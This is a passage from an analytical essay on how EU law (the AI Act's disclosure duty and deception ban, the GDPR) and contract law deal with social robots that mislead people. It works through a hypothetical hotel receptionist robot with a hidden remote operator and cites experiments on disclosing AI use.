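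This would have helped Elisabeth, the care home resident who asked whether a robot cat was alive, only if the cat counted as an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A cheap cat that meows when someone presses a sensor probably just follows fixed rules. Two residents could therefore have the same false belief about two similar cats, and only the maker of the more sophisticated one would have to correct it.

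### The exception for obvious cases

The provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with a machine. This standard comes from EU consumer law. The provider must first identify who is likely to meet the robot, including people it was not designed for, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice.

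The European Commission would limit the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that a person is dealing with a machine. A provider can rely on it more easily if the robot has visible mechanical parts, and less easily if it closely resembles a person or animal. The exception does not apply if the public has access to the robot and some of them, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, would find it less obvious that it is a machine. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers but not a lifelike robotic pet.

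This strictness is sensible, because a notice is easy to give and the people most likely to be mistaken are often those least able to protect themselves. But an obviously artificial robot can still mislead people in other ways. The man whose companion robot says "I missed you" has always known that it is a robot. Regular reminders would bring it closer to the transparent level of Babel and colleagues' framework, but he would not learn from them who profits from his affection.

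### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), but not the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. In Article 50, it changed only a paragraph about codes of practice.

A separate duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a way that software can detect, but a mark that only software can read does not inform a person standing in front of a robot. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, a period that has now ended too.

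The ban on harmful deception has applied since 2 February 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Omnibus introduced further bans, concerning sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. They do not change the rule on deception.

Breaking the Article 50 rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%.

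### The ban on harmful deception

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
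4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the full text of the third condition, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is very similar to Dougherty's test for a deal-breaker, except that the Act also requires significant harm.

For example, the ban would probably not cover the companion robot whose scripted sadness persuades its owner to pay for another month, because one monthly fee is unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the same script led him to spend his savings over several years.

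The word "purposefully" may also exclude some cases. A manufacturer that foresees a misunderstanding without intending it could argue that it used no deceptive technique, even though the ban covers unintended effects on behaviour. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* favour reading the Act's bans narrowly, because they restrict people's freedom the most and carry the highest fines.

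A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require deception, but it has the same harm threshold. This threshold is reasonable for an outright ban, since few people would want to fine a company 7% of its turnover for a robot's insincere compliment. But it means a deception can be legal under Article 5 and still invalidate a person's consent.

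### Consent to being recorded

The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in place. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. To be informed, they need to know at least who will use their data and for what purposes. Whoever relies on the consent must keep the request separate from other terms, make consent as easy to withdraw as to give, and be able to prove that it was given.

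The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on video devices that entering a marked area is not normally a clear enough action to count as legal consent. This standard is stricter than everyday morality, in which a guest can agree to being recorded by staying in the room after reading a clear notice.

The GDPR also permits some uses of personal data without consent, which is only one of its six legal grounds for using such data. For example, a hotel can often justify a security camera by its legitimate interest in preventing theft. It must still tell people about the recording, but it doesn't need their agreement.

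The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, which may apply to an owner whose robot films a dinner guest. The exemption does not cover a manufacturer that collects the footage for its own purposes.

### A receptionist that says it is a robot

Suppose a humanoid robot at a hotel's front desk greets a guest with "Hello, I'm a robot. I can check you in." It has a camera in each eye and an undisclosed one in its chest. Software handles simple questions, but when a conversation becomes difficult, an operator in another country listens in and types the replies. The guest asks the hotel not to put calls through to her room and explains that she is hiding from her former husband.

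She has agreed to check in with a machine and to let the hotel use what she says for her stay. She falsely believes that software is producing every answer, that nobody else is listening, and that the robot sees only through its eyes. The manufacturer caused these beliefs through the robot's design and scripted greeting, and the hotel is partly responsible if it knew about the operator and the third camera. If she had known the truth, she might still have checked in, but she might have asked to speak to the manager privately. Her agreement to stay at the hotel can therefore be valid even though she did not agree to tell a stranger about her former husband.

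The greeting probably satisfies Article 50(1), which requires that people be told they are dealing with something artificial. Mentioning AI would be safer, since a person can also control a robot. But the rule guards against machines that pass for people, whereas here the robot's human operator is hidden. The European Commission says that a service combining AI and human replies must disclose the AI ones, unless humans properly review and send them, but it does not say that anyone must disclose the human ones. If the operator controlled everything the robot did, there might be no AI system, in which case the Act would not apply.

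The guidelines also say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must disclose who they are acting for. This partly answers Danaher's question about whose motives a robot serves. It would not help much here, because the guest already knows the robot works for the hotel.

The GDPR protects the guest more. It covers live video feeds as well as stored recordings, and requires the hotel to tell her why it is collecting her data and who receives it. But the hotel is allowed to name only categories of recipients. A notice that mentions "service providers" could be accurate, and she could still read it without guessing that one of them is talking to her.

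If the hotel used software to infer guests' emotions from the chest camera's images of their faces, another part of Article 50 would require it to tell guests that the software was operating. According to the European Commission, this notice need not explain the software's purpose, but the GDPR would still require the hotel to explain it.

| What a guest might wrongly believe | Which rule would correct it |
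|---|---|
| The receptionist is human | Article 50(1) |
| Nobody outside the hotel can hear her | The GDPR, though perhaps only by naming a category of recipients |
| Software produces every answer | None clearly does |
| The robot sees only through its eyes | The GDPR requires notice of the filming, but not necessarily of each camera's position |
| The hotel uses the video only to check her in | The GDPR, which requires the hotel to state its purposes |
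| The robot is pleased to see her | None |

The table omits Article 5 because it bans certain practices and does not require anyone to correct a belief. Article 5 could apply if concealing the operator were likely to cause significant harm. Such harm is conceivable for a woman in hiding, but most guests would risk little more than embarrassment.

EU consumer law may fill some of the gaps, since it forbids traders from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product or service. A hotel could argue that its main service is the room. Someone who buys a household robot without knowing about its remote operators would have a much stronger complaint, because the operators may do much of the work the buyer is paying for.

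### What contract law assumes about meeting face to face

Contract law has dealt with similar mistakes for much longer. Berzuk and colleagues call the shared understanding behind a contract a "meeting of the minds". If the parties disagree about something essential without realising it, there is no contract.

Two English cases that the paper cites show that the law can treat mistaken identity differently in writing and in person. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a swindler ordered handkerchiefs by letter while posing as a respectable firm. The House of Lords held that the sellers had no contract with him, because they had meant to deal only with that firm. In *Lewis v Averay* (1971), a man selling his car accepted a bad cheque from a swindler posing as a well-known actor. The Court of Appeal held that there was a contract, because the seller presumably meant to deal with the man in front of him.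 The seller could have cancelled it until the swindler sold the car to an innocent buyer, who was allowed to keep it.

People who meet in person are presumed to know whom they are dealing with. That presumption is unreliable with a robot, because its body reveals so little about who or what is speaking. A guest at the desk can study the robot's face closely without discovering the operator, and she knows about as little as the handkerchief sellers did when they opened the letter. The robot's body may even leave her worse off than they were, because people know that a letter can come from anyone.

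Berzuk and colleagues argue that people dealing with a robot are not fully aware, at every conscious and unconscious level, that it is a mere machine. This makes it unfair to expect someone to protect herself just because she was there in person. The argument doesn't depend on people taking robots for living things, which Berzuk and colleagues don't claim.

Courts have already adjusted contract law for simpler machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, another English case the paper cites, a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at a car park. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, which were meant to exclude liability for injuries. The court held that these conditions came too late to bind him. Lord Denning said that a customer could swear at the machine, but it would stay unmoved. A social robot seems easier to reason with, though it may have no more power to change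 the terms.

Contract law would still not solve the guest's main problem. Her contract is with the hotel, and she knew which hotel she was booking. The deception about the operator resembles what fraud law treats as a side issue, so her booking would probably stand. Cancelling it would not help her much anyway, because the operator would still know her secret.

### Whether information repairs consent

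A better notice could tell the guest about both the operator and the camera. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information would be enough, for two main reasons.

One problem with telling people that they are dealing with a machine is that they may not understand or use the information. In research on privacy, people's choices about their data often did not match their stated preferences. Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, likewise argues that a person who does not understand a robot's real functions may not have given informed consent, but that more information will not always make people more aware.

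Their other reason is that a person can understand the facts and still respond to the robot as if it were alive. People can ignore a suggestion from an ordinary computer without feeling rude, but a robot standing in front of them seems to expect an answer. In their view, people may also trust the robot because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's decisions because they seem more objective than a person's.

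They also draw on work by Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo, who argue that designers can create vulnerability and that it is not a fixed status. The EU rules reflect this only in part. They give special attention to groups such as children and people with disabilities, although the Article 50 guidelines also call for reminders when users are in emotional distress. A healthy adult who has become attached to a robot over several lonely months may be as easy to influence as anyone in the listed groups.

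#### What disclosure changes

Experiments suggest that disclosure can affect behaviour a lot or hardly at all. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues had a chatbot or a human worker make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a machine, but purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this before the conversation.

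This is good evidence for a rule like Article 50(1), because it suggests that many customers would have answered differently if they had known they were dealing with a chatbot. But customers also saw the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable, even though the undisclosed chatbot had performed as well as skilled staff. Disclosure may have corrected the belief that they were dealing with a person while encouraging them to underestimate the chatbot's ability.

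In a more recent experiment, by contrast, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labels made no significant difference to how much messages persuaded people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. On average, the messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points.

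People knew the facts and the influence remained, but this supports Berzuk and colleagues less than it first appears to. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so readers had no particular reason to change their minds about the policy when they learned that the author was an AI. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

Neither experiment involved a robot. The study of children and a Nao robot is more like the receptionist's case. Disclosing the robot's operator corrected a belief, but the children felt just as close to the robot. The study did not test whether that closeness led them to agree to anything they would otherwise have refused.

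#### Consent does not require perfect rationality

This does not mean that the children, or adults in a similar position, could not agree to anything. Berzuk and colleagues themselves cite a 1990 article by Jon Merz and Baruch Fischhoff titled *Informed consent does not mean rational consent*. People agree to operations while terrified and buy houses because they like the light in the kitchen. If consent required them to be free of such influences, hardly anyone could consent to surgery or marriage. This view fits Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's finding that ordinary judgements of consent depend on a person's capacity for autonomy.

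This reply is right about most of what social robots do. A guest who knows that the receptionist is a machine with an operator, and chats to it because she likes its smile, has made an ordinary choice. The reply is weaker when someone wants to refuse and feels unable to, because information that corrects a misunderstanding cannot make an unwilling choice voluntary. The participants who kept protesting but went on with their menial tasks were in this position.

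Berzuk and colleagues end with two design goals that match these two problems. The first is to reduce the mismatch between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and the second is to preserve people's autonomy instead of relying on potentially deceptive behaviour. They accept that neither goal is fully achievable, and advise designers to concentrate on the effects that most damage a person's decision about whether to interact with the robot.

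To meet the first goal, the hotel would have to remove the chest camera or make it conspicuous, and have the robot say "A member of our support team is joining us and can see and hear you" before the operator connects. To meet the second, it would have to keep a staffed desk within reach and use a robot that doesn't look hurt when a guest walks over to the desk. The guest could then decide whom to tell about her former husband before she mentioned him.
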